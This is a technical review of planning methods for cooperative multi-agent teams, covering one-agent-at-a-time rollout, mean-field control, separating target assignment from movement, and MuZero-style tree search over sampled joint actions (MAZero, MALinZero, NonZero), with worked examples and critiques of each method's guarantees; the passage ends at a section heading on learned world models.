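Standard rollout evaluates every joint action, so $m$ agents with $C$ actions each need $C^m$ evaluations. Choosing one agent's action at a time needs only $Cm$. For ten agents with five actions each, that is 50 evaluations instead of $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$. Each evaluation still simulates the whole team, often many times, so total computing time grows faster than the number of evaluations.

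Bertsekas gives an example with two spiders hunting two stationary flies on a line. Under the base policy, each spider walks towards the nearest fly. If the flies are at positions 0 and 10 and the spiders at 6 and 8, both spiders walk right. The spider at 8 catches its fly after two steps, and the other then needs eight more to reach the fly at 0, for a total of ten. Multiagent rollout first simulates both moves for the spider at 6. The hunt takes ten steps if it moves right and eight if it moves left, even though the base policy turns it round again on the next step, so it moves left. The same comparison sends it left at every later step. The spiders therefore split up, although the base policy has no rule for this, and the hunt takes six steps, the minimum possible.

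### Why the improvement guarantee survives

The new policy is never worse than the base policy, for the simple reason that each agent can keep its base-policy action. With two agents,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = Q^{\pi}(s, \pi_1(s), \pi_2(s)) \le Q^{\pi}(s, \tilde{a}_1, \pi_2(s)) \le Q^{\pi}(s, \tilde{a}_1, \tilde{a}_2)$$

Agent 1's choice gives the first inequality and agent 2's choice gives the second. The chain has one more link for each additional agent.

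This shows that it helps to improve one joint action and then return to the base policy. Bertsekas works backwards from the end of the task to extend the argument to a team that improves its actions at every step. At the last step, the inequalities are enough. At the step before, the calculation assumes that the team will finish with the base policy. The team's actual final step is at least as good, so the total can't be lower than calculated. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step. With truncated simulations or estimated values, the guarantee holds only up to an error.

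Splitting each time step into $m$ smaller ones also explains the result. After agent 1 chooses, the problem moves to an artificial intermediate state $(s, a_1)$, then to $(s, a_1, a_2)$, until the last choice triggers the real transition. The new problem has the same solutions, with far fewer actions per state but many more states. The extra states add little computation in rollout because the planner evaluates only the ones it reaches. In SeqWM, a planner with a learned model, the agents also decide in sequence.

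Every agent needs the current state and the choices of the agents before it. If the agents choose simultaneously, each assuming that the others will follow the base policy, the guarantee fails. In one of Bertsekas's examples, two agents incur a joint cost of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if their choices differ. Under the base policy, both choose 0. Each agent calculates that switching to 1 would eliminate the cost, so both switch and the cost doubles. If agent 2 receives agent 1's choice first, it stays at 0 and the cost is 0.

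### Where one-at-a-time improvement stops

The team can repeat the whole process, with each improved policy as the next base policy. Bertsekas proves that, for a finite problem with discounting and a suitable rule for ties, this stops after finitely many rounds at an *agent-by-agent optimum*. At such a point no single agent can improve the team's result by changing its own action, but several agents might do so by changing together. A simple payoff table shows the problem:

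| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses A** | 5 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses B** | 0 | 10 |

If the base policy has both agents choose A, the team receives 5. Agent 1 compares 5 for staying with 0 for switching, and stays. Agent 2 does the same. More rounds or a different agent order wouldn't change the result. Standard rollout compares all four joint actions and finds that the team receives 10 if both agents switch. Variable elimination also finds this, because the two agents share an edge.

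The order in which the agents choose matters from other starting points. Suppose the base policy has agent 1 choose B and agent 2 choose A, for a payoff of 0. If agent 1 chooses first, it switches to A and the team stays at 5. If agent 2 chooses first, it switches to B and the team receives 10.

Bertsekas argues that a simple base policy is unlikely to be an agent-by-agent optimum, so one round of improvement will usually help. This is plausible, but we can infer little from it about how good the policy is after many rounds, because those rounds are designed to lead to such an optimum. For some problems, an agent-by-agent optimum is also a joint optimum, for instance when the cost is a differentiable, strictly convex function of the agents' choices. A planner could also let agents choose in pairs, which would solve the example above but not a task in which three agents have to switch together.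 Bertsekas notes that such methods may offer no meaningful guarantee of success.

### Tests with repair and warehouse robots

*Multiagent Rollout and Policy Iteration for POMDP* (Bhattacharya, Badyal and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on robots that repair a network of 32 locations. Each robot observes damage only at its own location, but the robots share their observations and so have a common belief. Under the base policy, a robot repairs its current location if that is damaged and otherwise moves towards the nearest damaged one, so robots tend to travel together and duplicate each other's work.

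One-at-a-time rollout reduced the average cost from 5,347 to 992 with eight robots, and from 4,667 to 799 with ten. Standard rollout could not handle teams that large. With four robots, standard rollout achieved the lowest cost of all the methods, but one-at-a-time rollout came close with much less computation. This suggests that agent-by-agent optima added little to the cost in this task, although the two methods could be compared only on small teams.

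Bhattacharya and colleagues also tried choosing the order in which the robots' actions are fixed. Their planner optimizes each robot's action separately, fixes the action that gives the best predicted result, and repeats this for the remaining robots. For $m$ robots, this takes $m(m+1)/2$ optimizations, so ten robots need 55 instead of 10. It improved results modestly but consistently. When the robots could not tell each other their choices, the results depended strongly on where they started. Robots that began at the same location could perform very poorly and move back and forth.

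The largest teams were in *Multiagent Rollout with Reshuffling for Warehouse Robots Path Planning* (Emanuelsson, Penacho Riveiros and colleagues, 2022), where 100 to 200 robots delivered 1,183 items in a simulated warehouse of 47 by 115 cells. Each robot has five actions, so one pass through a team of 200 takes at most 1,000 evaluations, whereas checking every joint action would take about 6 × 10¹³⁹. If the chosen joint action would cause an immediate collision, the planner shuffles the robots' order at random and tries again. It needed fewer than two reshuffles on average.

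The robots completed every delivery without a collision in all 200 trials for each team size. Emanuelsson and colleagues compared this with a version of cooperative A*, which plans the robots' paths in a fixed order and treats earlier paths as moving obstacles. The success rate of cooperative A* fell to about 60 per cent with 200 robots, but its average cost was lower when it succeeded. Reshuffling therefore made the planner more reliable, but not more efficient on the trials that both methods completed. The warehouse was a favourable case for rollout because the simulator was deterministic and shortest paths provided a good base policy.

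### Planning for a crowd

One-at-a-time rollout still has to consider each agent. *Mean-field control* avoids this for large teams of interchangeable agents by planning over the distribution $\mu$ of the agents' states, such as the fraction of drones in each district. The planner chooses one policy for everybody, which specifies what fraction of the agents in each state should take each action. If $\nu_t$ is the resulting distribution of actions, the next distribution of states is

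$$\mu_{t+1}(x') = \sum_{x,a} \mu_t(x)\,\pi_t(a \mid x, \mu_t)\,P(x' \mid x, a, \mu_t, \nu_t)$$

The number of agents does not appear in this equation, but planning can still be difficult because a distribution over 25 districts is a point in a 24-dimensional space.

The equation describes an infinitely large team, in which the randomness in individual choices averages out. If each agent independently goes north with probability one half, the fraction going north typically differs from 50 per cent by about 16 percentage points in a team of ten, 5 in a team of 100 and 0.5 in a team of 10,000. The difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

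The error in the team's predicted value shrinks at the same rate. *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* (2020) proves that, for any policy in the class it considers, the value for $n$ agents differs from the mean-field value by at most $C/\sqrt{n}$. The constant $C$ does not depend on $n$, but it grows with $\sqrt{|X|} + \sqrt{d}$, where a single agent has $|X|$ states and $d$ actions. When each agent has many possible states, the team must therefore be larger for the approximation to work well.

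The proof requires identical agents, and rewards, transitions and policies that respond smoothly to changes in the population. It also requires

$$\gamma\,(2L_P + 1)(1 + L_{\Pi}) < 1$$

where $L_P$ and $L_{\Pi}$ bound how sharply the transition probabilities and the policies respond. With γ = 0.9, the product of the two brackets must stay below 1.11, and with γ = 0.99 below about 1.01. The theorem therefore covers long-horizon problems only if the agents' movements depend very weakly on the rest of the population. The approximation may work outside these limits, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

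Later work relaxed some of these conditions. *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)* (Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri, 2022) obtained an error of the same order for teams that must satisfy a constraint as well as maximize reward. The $\sqrt{d}$ term disappears if the distribution of states affects the agents but the distribution of actions does not. The paper's learning algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to $e^{-6}$ to reach an error of order $e$, so halving the error takes 64 times as many samples.

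*On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)* (2021) also bounds the error when there are several types of agent. The bound includes a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{N_k}$ for each class of $N_k$ agents, so the smallest class can dominate. In a port with 1,000 trucks and 4 cranes, the trucks would contribute about 0.03 and the cranes 0.5, before constants.

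*Can Mean Field Control (MFC) Approximate Cooperative Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)* (2022) considers agents that do not all influence each other equally, and gives a bound with an explicit constant. For $d$ actions and $n$ agents, the differences between the actual and predicted distributions of actions, summed over all actions, are at most $\sqrt{d/n}$ on average. With five actions, this bound is 0.07 for 1,000 agents but 0.71 for ten, where the largest possible total is 2.

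Averaging does not remove shocks that hit every agent at once, such as a storm over the whole fleet. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models in which these shocks, called common noise, make the distribution itself random, so the planner must prepare for several possible distributions.

Small teams also need more precise coordination than a distribution can provide. A mean-field plan for the three robots and three landmarks might send a third of the population to each landmark, which would cover them perfectly if the team were infinite. If three robots follow this plan by each choosing a landmark independently at random, they cover all three only 22 per cent of the time. With 3,000 robots, each landmark would receive about 1,000, give or take 26.

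### Separating assignment from movement

When $n$ robots must cover $n$ targets, a planner can assign a target to each robot and let the robot plan its own route. There are $n!$ possible assignments, but finding the best one is easy if the quantity to be minimized is a sum of separate terms, one for each robot and its target. Suppose robot 1 is two steps from target A and three from target B, while robot 2 is three steps from A and eight from B. Sending robot 1 to A, its nearest target, gives a total of ten steps, and the opposite assignment gives six. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment in time proportional to $n^3$, which is about two million for 128 robots, whereas 128 robots with five actions each have about 3 × 10⁸⁹ joint actions.

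Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove when this division is justified. Let $j_t(s, z)$ be the lowest expected cost for one agent to travel from $s$ to target $z$ in the time left after step $t$. For agents at $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and an equal number of targets, the lowest average cost $J_t$ that the team can achieve satisfies

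$$J_t \le \min_{\sigma} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} j_t(s_i, z_{\sigma(i)})$$

where $\sigma$ assigns one target to each agent. The right-hand side is the cost of a plan that the team could actually carry out, by fixing the best assignment and having every agent follow its best route. The best plan of all cannot cost more.

If movement is deterministic, the two sides are equal, so separating assignment from movement does as well as planning them together. With random movement, a team can sometimes do better by swapping targets mid-route, for instance when a gust of wind blows one robot towards another's landmark. Pezzetti and colleagues bound this advantage by a sum over the remaining steps. Each term is the typical distance between two random outcomes of the same action, multiplied by the rate at which the remaining cost changes with position.

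The theorem requires identical agents that do not affect each other's movement or running costs. The team's goal must be to match its final positions to a set of targets. This setting is much narrower than general cooperation, but it includes tasks such as delivery and area coverage.

The SALT method learns an estimate of $j_t$ and a single policy that takes an agent's own state and target as input. In the experiments, it learned both by trial and error in a simulator, but a planner with a model could compute the same costs by single-agent dynamic programming. During training, each agent keeps its target for the whole episode, and every agent's experience improves the shared policy. After training, the planner can recompute the assignment at every step, which recovers some of the benefit of swapping targets.

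The scaling experiment compared SALT with MAPPO, a standard method that trains the agents' policies using a value function for the whole team. Both used the same learning algorithm, PPO. Teams of 2 to 128 agents had to reach as many targets on a grid as there were agents, while random disturbances affected each agent independently. The grid grew with the team to keep the density of targets roughly constant.

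SALT reached a 99 per cent success rate in getting teams of up to 128 agents to their targets. MAPPO did not reach 70 per cent with eight agents within two billion interactions with the environment. Where both methods reached the same success rate, SALT needed up to 480 times fewer interactions. These results are averages over five training runs.

This is strong evidence for using the structure when it exists, but weaker evidence about how the two learning methods compare. MAPPO had to learn which agent should take which target, whereas SALT assigned targets with an exact algorithm.

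Pezzetti and colleagues also compared SALT with six multi-agent learning methods on a fixed grid with seven agents. SALT's average travel times were 23 to 61 per cent shorter, and versions of SALT with four different learning algorithms performed similarly. The advantage therefore probably comes from the separation rather than the choice of learning algorithm.

A more realistic test used the road network of southern Manhattan, with 2,087 intersections, traffic lights and random congestion. SALT trained with 20 vehicles and then controlled fleets of 1 to 100 without retraining. The baseline assigned vehicles once, by shortest distance, and ignored the lights and congestion. SALT's median improvement in travel time over this baseline was 14.8 per cent for a single vehicle and 21.3 per cent for 100. A single vehicle with one delivery has no assignment to optimize, so most of the improvement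 seems to come from better routes. The test included no other multi-agent learning method because Pezzetti and colleagues thought training one on such a large network would take too much computation.

The separation remains nearly optimal if agents affect each other only slightly, for example by slowing traffic a little. Pezzetti and colleagues prove a bound on the loss, and the bound grows with the strength of the interaction. The result does not cover collisions or hard limits on capacity. If all three robots must pass through one narrow doorway, the assignment still gives each a landmark, but the planner also has to decide which robot goes through first.

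## Tree search over a sample of joint actions

A planner that has to learn its model may start without a coordination graph showing which agents affect each other. One series of programs based on MuZero uses whole joint actions as the branches of the search tree, but includes only a few at each node. The programs differ mainly in how they choose those few and how they estimate the value of joint actions they have not tried.

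### Sampled MuZero

MuZero creates a branch for every action each time it adds a node. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, changed this rule for problems with too many actions to list. Their program, Sampled MuZero, draws $K$ actions from a proposal distribution $\beta$, normally the policy network's own probabilities, and creates branches only for those. It then selects branches by the score

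$$Q(s,a) + \frac{\hat{\beta}(a)}{\beta(a)}\cdot\frac{c\,P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}$$

where $\hat{\beta}(a)$ is the fraction of the $K$ draws that produced action $a$. Everything else is the same as in MuZero's formula.

The ratio stops the search from penalizing unlikely actions twice. Suppose $K$ is 10 and an action has a prior of 0.01. The action appears in about one search in ten, usually drawn only once, which makes $\hat{\beta}$ 0.1 in that search. If the proposals come straight from the policy, the corrected prior is also 0.1, which averages to 0.01 over many searches. Without the ratio, the action would have a prior of 0.01 in only a tenth of the searches, or about 0.001 on average.

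Hubert and colleagues prove that the policy improvement computed from sampled actions approaches the improvement computed from all actions as $K$ grows. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The error also depends on the proposal distribution $\beta$. It is large when a full search would favour actions that $\beta$ rarely produces, as is usually the case for a large team with imperfect priors.

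Small samples worked well in practice. Go has 362 possible moves, and a program that considered 50 at each node played almost as well as one that considered them all. On Ms. Pac-Man, with 18 actions, two samples were too few but three were nearly enough. Each of these settings had only one training run.

A test with a simulated humanoid is closer to a team problem. The body has 21 controls, and the policy chooses one of seven settings for each control separately, much as 21 agents would each choose one of seven actions. This gives 7²¹ ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁷ combinations, yet three samples per node were enough to learn to run. In six training runs, using more than ten samples brought no further improvement. This is probably because a body with one joint slightly off can still run. Two robots that need to pass each other in a corridor have less room for error.

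Hubert and colleagues also tested the correction on the humanoid. It mattered most with five samples per node, and less when the program evaluated every sampled action at the root before starting the search.

### MAZero's model of a team

MAZero (Liu et al., 2024) applies this kind of search to teams. It samples ten joint actions per node and runs 100 simulations per decision. The joint prior is the product of the agents' individual probabilities, so the chance of sampling a particular coordinated move still falls quickly as the team grows.

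Its main change to MuZero is in the model. A straightforward adaptation would treat the team as one large agent, with a single hidden state and a single network for the dynamics. MAZero gives each agent $i$ its own hidden state $s^i$ and predicts the next one in two stages:

$$e^1, \dots, e^n = e_\theta(s^1, \dots, s^n, a^1, \dots, a^n)$$
$$s^i_{\text{next}} = g_\theta(s^i, a^i, e^i)$$

In the first stage, a communication block summarizes for each agent what the others are doing. It uses attention, a method by which a neural network learns how much weight to give each part of its input. In the second stage, a dynamics network combines the summary $e^i$ with the agent's own state and action. Without the summary, the model could not predict that two Marines firing at the same enemy will kill it when neither would alone.

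All agents share one dynamics network, so one recorded step of a ten-agent battle provides ten training examples. The policy network is also shared and uses only an agent's own hidden state, which is computed from that agent's last four observations. The reward and value networks are central and take the whole team as input.

When Liu and colleagues replaced this division with a flattened model, the program learned to win only on the simplest map they tried, 2m_vs_1z, where two Marines fight one enemy. Removing either the communication block or the sharing of parameters also substantially reduced performance. All of these versions faced the same number of joint actions, so the results concern how easily a network learns the dynamics.

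### Optimistic search and a weighted policy loss

MuZero averages the results of its simulations, which makes sense when the same action can have different outcomes by chance. MAZero's model is deterministic, so an action always leads to the same predicted state. A poor result further down the tree only means that the search tried a poor continuation, which the team can avoid.

MAZero therefore averages only the best estimates at each depth below a node, which are the top quarter in the published settings. Suppose the search has tried four joint actions from a node once each, and they lead to values of 2, 4, 6 and 12. The ordinary average is 6, while the optimistic estimate at that depth is 12. Each further level down the tree multiplies an estimate's weight by 0.8, because model errors accumulate along a rollout. The search then replaces $Q$ with the *advantage*, which is the reward for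 an action plus the discounted optimistic value of the next state, minus the network's predicted value for the current state.

Optimism is risky because the highest estimates may be the ones with the largest errors. Liu and colleagues varied both settings on a map with eight Marines and found that optimism consistently made learning faster and that the discount for depth helped. But the argument for optimism depends on the environment being nearly deterministic. If chance decided the outcomes, the planner could not choose only the good ones.

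MAZero also changes how the policy learns from the search. The visit counts that MuZero's policy learns to imitate record only how the sampled actions compared with one another. If all ten sampled joint actions are bad, the policy still learns to imitate the least bad one. MAZero multiplies each action's term in the loss by $e^{A/3}$, where $A$ is its advantage:

$$-\sum_{\mathbf{a}} \omega(\mathbf{a} \mid s)\,e^{A(s,\mathbf{a})/3}\,\log \pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s)$$

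Here $\omega$ is the share of visits that each sampled joint action received. An action with an advantage of 3 has a weight of 2.7, and one with an advantage of −3 has a weight of 0.37, so if both received the same number of visits, the first changes the policy about seven times as much as the second.

In a simple test with 100 actions, where the learner could sample only two at a time, it learned much faster with the weighted loss than with imitation. The two techniques also helped single agents with large action sets. On the Walker2D task, a simulated walking body with six joints and seven settings for each, the full program scored 5,189 ± 382 after a million steps, compared with 4,266 ± 509 without the two techniques. On a lunar landing task with 400 actions, both versions reached nearly the same score, but the full program reached it sooner.

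### What the StarCraft results show

Liu and colleagues compared MAZero with six other methods on eight SMAC maps, four easy and four hard, with ten training runs per method. Five of the other methods were model-free. The sixth, MAMBA, learns a world model and uses it for background planning. MAZero won more often than all six with the same amount of experience, and it needed less computing time than MAMBA.

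The clearest gain was on 2c_vs_64zg, where two Colossi, large walking machines, fight 64 small enemies. Each Colossus has up to 70 actions, so the pair has at most 70² = 4,900 joint actions. The ten Marines on 10m_vs_11m have only 17 actions each but up to 17¹⁰ ≈ 2 × 10¹² joint actions. The gain on 2c_vs_64zg is therefore better evidence that the search handles many actions per agent than that it handles many agents. Liu and colleagues also attribute the gain to the number of actions per agent, and compare it to MuZero's success at Go.

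MAZero also did well with ten Marines, winning 92 ± 6 per cent of battles after a million steps. Liu and colleagues gave no win rates for larger teams, although their motivating example has 27 Marines.

Search during play needs every agent's observations. Without it, each agent can follow the learned policy using only its own, and the team kept about 90 per cent of its performance on average. The loss varied by map, with the win rate falling from 95 to 62 per cent on 2s_vs_1sc but only from 92 to 86 per cent on 10m_vs_11m. The policies had thus absorbed most of the benefit of planning during training. However, comparisons between MAZero with search and methods such as QMIX, whose agents act on local observations, partly reflect the extra information that search uses.

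### MALinZero's additive model

MAZero's search learns nothing about a joint action it has not sampled. Tang, Chen and Lan (2025), in *MALinZero*, let each result inform the estimates for other joint actions by assuming that the return is a sum of separate contributions. If $\theta_i(a_i)$ is the contribution of agent $i$ when it takes action $a_i$, the return is

$$X = \sum_i \theta_i(a_i) + \text{noise}$$

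This is the value function of a coordination graph with no edges. For $n$ agents with $d$ actions each, the planner has to estimate $nd$ numbers at each node instead of $d^n$. Eight agents with ten actions each need 80 instead of 10⁸. (The paper prints the number of joint actions in this example as 8¹⁰, with the base and exponent swapped.)

The search writes each joint action as a vector $\mathbf{a}$ of $nd$ zeros and ones, with a single one in each agent's block. It fits the contributions to the returns it has observed by a form of least squares, and keeps a matrix $V$ that records which individual actions it has tried, and in which combinations. The *LinUCT* rule then chooses

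$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}}\left[\hat{\theta}^\top \mathbf{a} + \beta\sqrt{\mathbf{a}^\top V^{-1}\mathbf{a}}\right]$$

where β here sets the amount of exploration. The first term is the estimated return. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is small if the search has already learned about the parts of the joint action, even if it has never tried them together.

The payoff table from the previous section shows how the additive assumption can fail. Two agents receive 5 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. Suppose the search has tried each joint action once, except (B, B). Switching either agent alone from A to B lowered the return by 5. An additive model therefore predicts 5 − 5 − 5 = −5 for (B, B), but the true payoff is 10.

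The exploration bonus can still lead the search to try (B, B). With very little regularization, the square root is 1 for each of the three tried joint actions and √3 ≈ 1.73 for (B, B), so the search would try (B, B) next only if β exceeded about 13.7. Once the search has tried all four joint actions equally often, the least-squares fit gives 1.25 for (A, A), 3.75 for each mismatch and 6.25 for (B, B). These values are wrong but rank the best joint action first.

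In other tasks, the additive model cannot represent the rewards however much data it has. For example, two robots might each choose between two landmarks, earning 10 if they go to different ones and nothing if they go to the same one. Each landmark is equally good on average for each robot, so the best additive fit is 5 for all four joint actions. The search therefore can't use the model to favor sending the robots to different landmarks.

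To limit such mistakes, Tang and colleagues penalize underestimates more than overestimates, with weights of 1 and 0.75 in their experiments. This makes the search less likely to dismiss a good joint action because other joint actions that share some of its parts did badly. However, the adjustment cannot represent an interaction. In the landmark example, it would raise all four estimates equally.

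The rule inside the tree also multiplies the bonus by the policy's prior for the joint action. A node starts with a sample of joint actions. On later visits, the search uses LinUCT to look for a better one in the whole joint action space, until the node has its maximum number of branches. This lets MALinZero add joint actions that sampling missed. The additive assumption affects only this search at each node, because the learned dynamics, reward and value networks still model the team as a whole.

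### What the regret bound assumes

*Regret* is the total reward that a planner loses by not choosing the best joint action every time. Tang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, LinUCT's regret after $T$ choices is of order

$$nd\,\sqrt{\mu T}\,\ln T$$

where $\mu$ bounds the curvature of the loss function. The average loss per choice therefore falls towards zero, and the number of joint actions does not appear in the bound.

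The proof assumes that the true return is additive, plus zero-mean noise, so it doesn't cover the payoff table or the two landmarks. It also assumes fixed contributions, whereas the returns at a node of a search tree change as the search finds better continuations below it. Finally, the rule must find the joint action with the highest score. The estimated return alone is easy to maximize one agent at a time, but the uncertainty bonus depends on the combination of actions. Tang and colleagues suggest an approximation that guarantees at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the maximum, but their regret proof uses the exact maximum.

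The bound describes how regret grows over many choices, but the searches in the experiments were short. In the game with eight agents and ten actions each, the planner ran 50 simulations per decision, fewer than the 80 contributions it had to estimate at a single node. With so little data, its choices must depend heavily on the learned priors and on the regularization, which pulls poorly estimated contributions towards zero.

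### NonZero's changes by one or two agents

*NonZero* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later program from some of the same researchers, is designed to find improvements that an additive model misses. It keeps a small set of candidate joint actions at each node and proposes new ones by changing the actions of one or two agents. With eight agents and ten actions each, a joint action can be changed in 8 × 9 = 72 ways by altering one agent's action and in 28 × 81 = 2,268 ways by altering two, compared with 10⁸ possible joint actions. The program samples from these changes instead of checking them all.

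For a single agent's change $u$, the program uses the predicted gain $\Delta_u = \eta(\mathbf{a}^{(u)}) - \eta(\mathbf{a})$, where $\eta$ is the predicted return and $\mathbf{a}^{(u)}$ is the joint action after the change. For changes $u$ and $v$ by two different agents, it computes the *mixed difference*

$$\Delta^2_{u,v} = \eta(\mathbf{a}^{(u,v)}) - \eta(\mathbf{a}^{(u)}) - \eta(\mathbf{a}^{(v)}) + \eta(\mathbf{a})$$

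This is the part of the result that comes from making the two changes together. Adding it to the two separate gains gives the total gain from changing both agents.

In the payoff table, suppose both agents currently choose A. If either switches alone, the return falls by 5. The mixed difference for both switching is 10 − 0 − 0 + 5 = 15, so switching together raises the return by −5 − 5 + 15 = 5. A search that looked at one agent at a time would stay at (A, A), but one that used the mixed difference could find the joint switch. The additive model underestimated the return of (B, B) by this same 15. When returns are additive, the mixed difference is always zero.

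A change can have a positive mixed difference and still lower the total reward. Suppose three robots earn a total of 5 by working separately, 10 if all three lift a crate together, and nothing if only one or two of them try. When two robots switch to lifting, the mixed difference is 0 − 0 − 0 + 5 = 5, but the total gain is −5.

### Where the guarantee stops

The crate example also shows why NonZero's guarantee is local. Tang and colleagues prove that the search moves towards a joint action whose return no single agent or pair of agents could improve by more than a small amount. This condition is stronger than an agent-by-agent optimum, which considers changes by only one agent. But three robots working separately already satisfy it, because all three must switch to improve the return. Guaranteeing the best joint action for arbitrary returns would take a number of samples that grows with $d^n$,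 since the combinations already tried might give no information about the best one.

The proof shows that the search spends at most on the order of $T^{3/4}$ of its $T$ steps away from such local optima. Running the search for sixteen times as many steps therefore raises the bound by a factor of eight and halves the fraction of steps that the bound allows away from a local optimum. The proof requires that the return and the interactions between agents change by only a limited amount when one agent acts differently.

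It also treats the learned reward model at a node as correct. NonZero uses this model's predictions to calculate the differences, without trying the changes in the environment. If the model wrongly predicts that two robots can enter a doorway together, the mixed difference for that move will also be wrong.

The choice of function for $\eta$ may be a further limitation. The program predicts returns with

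$$\eta(\mathbf{a}) = c\,\operatorname{asinh}\!\left(\alpha\,\mathbf{w}^\top \psi(\mathbf{a})\right)$$

where $\psi(\mathbf{a})$ describes the joint action and $\mathbf{w}$ contains weights. The asinh function bends the scale but always increases. If $\psi$ simply lists each agent's action, then $\eta$ ranks joint actions in the same order as a sum of separate contributions. No such sum can rank both (A, A) and (B, B) above both mismatches, because the two matching pairs and the two mismatches contain the same individual actions and so have equal totals. To represent the payoff table, $\psi$ must therefore contain information about combinations.

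Tang and colleagues argue that the shape of this function makes approximate local maxima effectively global. That is reasonable if $\eta$ is an increasing function of a sum, since each agent can then find its best action separately. But such a function has none of the traps that the mixed difference is supposed to detect. If $\psi$ can represent those traps, local maxima such as the three robots working separately can again be worse than the best joint action.

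The paper also derives an exponential advantage for NonZero over a standard bandit algorithm. The derivation compares the standard algorithm on arbitrary returns with NonZero on returns that fit its own function, so the advantage depends on that function describing the task well.

### Results for MALinZero and NonZero

Both programs were tested in matrix games, in which all agents choose an action and receive a payoff from a table. The largest game had eight agents with ten actions each, and the planners used 50 simulations and three sampled joint actions per node. The scores for MAZero are the same in both papers, so the results can be set side by side:

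| Payoff | Steps of experience | MAZero | MALinZero | NonZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1,000 | 618.8 ± 16.9 | 637.1 ± 15.8 | 641.3 ± 16.4 |
| Sum | 2,000 | 692.7 ± 14.5 | 705.2 ± 15.7 | 712.4 ± 16.2 |
| Sum plus noise | 1,000 | 615.2 ± 18.7 | 630.1 ± 16.3 | 637.2 ± 17.1 |
| Sum plus noise | 2,000 | 672.3 ± 16.1 | 693.4 ± 15.6 | 697.1 ± 16.4 |

MALinZero scored 2 to 3 per cent higher than MAZero, and NonZero 3 to 4 per cent higher. The larger gains highlighted in the papers, up to 11 per cent for MALinZero and 14 per cent for NonZero, are over baselines other than MAZero. NonZero's lead over MALinZero was about 1 per cent or less, and always less than half the spread in either program's scores.

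These games are a poor test of coordination. In the version both papers call linear, the payoff is a sum of one number per agent, as MALinZero assumes. The "non-linear" version adds random noise to the same sum. Neither version deliberately rewards agents for changing their actions together, so the results cannot show whether NonZero escapes traps like the one in the payoff table.

Removing the second-order part of NonZero's training still lowered its scores in matrix games, and by more than removing the network that sets each node's initial parameters. These games have no systematic interactions to find, so the benefit may have come from the additional training targets, which make the predicted returns more accurate in general.

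The StarCraft results are more informative because units in a battle do affect each other. Each program was tested on three SMAC maps and three SMACv2 maps, with three training runs per map, 100 simulations per decision and seven sampled joint actions per node. Tang and colleagues report win rates above 95 per cent for MALinZero on all three SMAC maps. It needed 50 to 70 per cent fewer steps than MAZero to reach the same win rate. NonZero exceeded 96 per cent on its three SMAC maps, with the same reduction in steps.

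On SMACv2, where memorized sequences are less useful, MALinZero won about twice as often as the other methods on two maps and nearly twice as often on the third. Tang and colleagues report that NonZero won nearly twice as often as the best competing method on two of the maps. All the SMACv2 teams had five agents, so these experiments don't show whether the advantage holds for larger teams.

The comparison handicapped MAZero, which sampled seven joint actions per node instead of the ten its designers used. They had found that MAZero did worse on two SMAC maps when they cut the sample from ten to five and the simulations from 100 to 50. The reduction here was smaller and probably doesn't account for a doubled win rate, but it may explain part of the difference.

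NonZero's experiments also did not include MALinZero as a baseline. The two programs had nearly identical results on SMAC and were not compared directly on SMACv2, so there is little evidence that considering pairs of agents improved on the additive model. There is better evidence that both programs learn more than MAZero from the same amount of experience.

### The price of each assumption

Each program learns faster by assuming more about how the agents' contributions combine. MAZero samples each agent's action independently, so it finds a coordinated move only if every agent's part comes up in the same sample. MALinZero can estimate the value of an untried joint action, provided that this value is roughly the sum of the agents' contributions. NonZero allows for interactions between two agents, but it accepts a joint action that could be improved only if three or more agents changed their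 actions together.

A more flexible model would need more data. For eight agents with ten actions each, adding a table for every pair of agents would raise the number of values to estimate from 80 to 2,880. A search with 50 or 100 simulations cannot estimate that many at each node, so most of the information would have to come from networks trained on earlier experience.

The three robots with the crate would be difficult for all of these programs. If the robots' policies give lifting a low probability, random samples will rarely include a joint action in which all three lift. Lifting by one or two robots earns nothing, so neither an additive estimate based on those attempts nor a search that changes two robots' actions at a time would lead all three to try lifting together.

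## Learned world models that split the joint action by agent

A world model can take every agent's action as input without treating the joint action as one of $d^n$ choices, either by giving each agent its own predictor or by feeding the agents' actions into the prediction one at a time. Three such models, MARIE, DIMA and MA-JEPA, are used only to train policies, which doesn't require finding the best joint action. In SeqWM, each robot does use its model to search when it acts, but only over its own actions.

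### One central model or many local ones

A central model predicts the whole team's next state from the current state and the joint action. A local model predicts one agent's next observation from that agent's own history and action.

Suppose an enemy has 10 points of health and a Marine's shot removes 6, so the enemy dies only if two Marines fire at it. Suppose also that in the training data, Marine B fired in 30 per cent of the steps in which Marine A did. A local model for A can only predict a 30 per cent chance of a kill when A fires, whereas a central model receives both Marines' actions as input and can predict whether the enemy dies. The local estimate also becomes outdated once B's policy changes.

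Local models can also make inconsistent predictions. Suppose two Marines are watching the same enemy, and each one's model independently samples whether it dies, with a 30 per cent chance of death. The predictions differ in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42 per cent of imagined futures. In those futures, one Marine's model continues the battle with the enemy alive, while the other's continues with it dead. A central model avoids this by sampling one next state for all agents.

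Central models have larger inputs and outputs, and agents can run them during execution only by sharing their observations. Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt (2026) also point out in *MA-JEPA* that a policy that learns from a central model's hidden state comes to rely on information it will lack when the agents act alone.

### MARIE's local models with a shared summary

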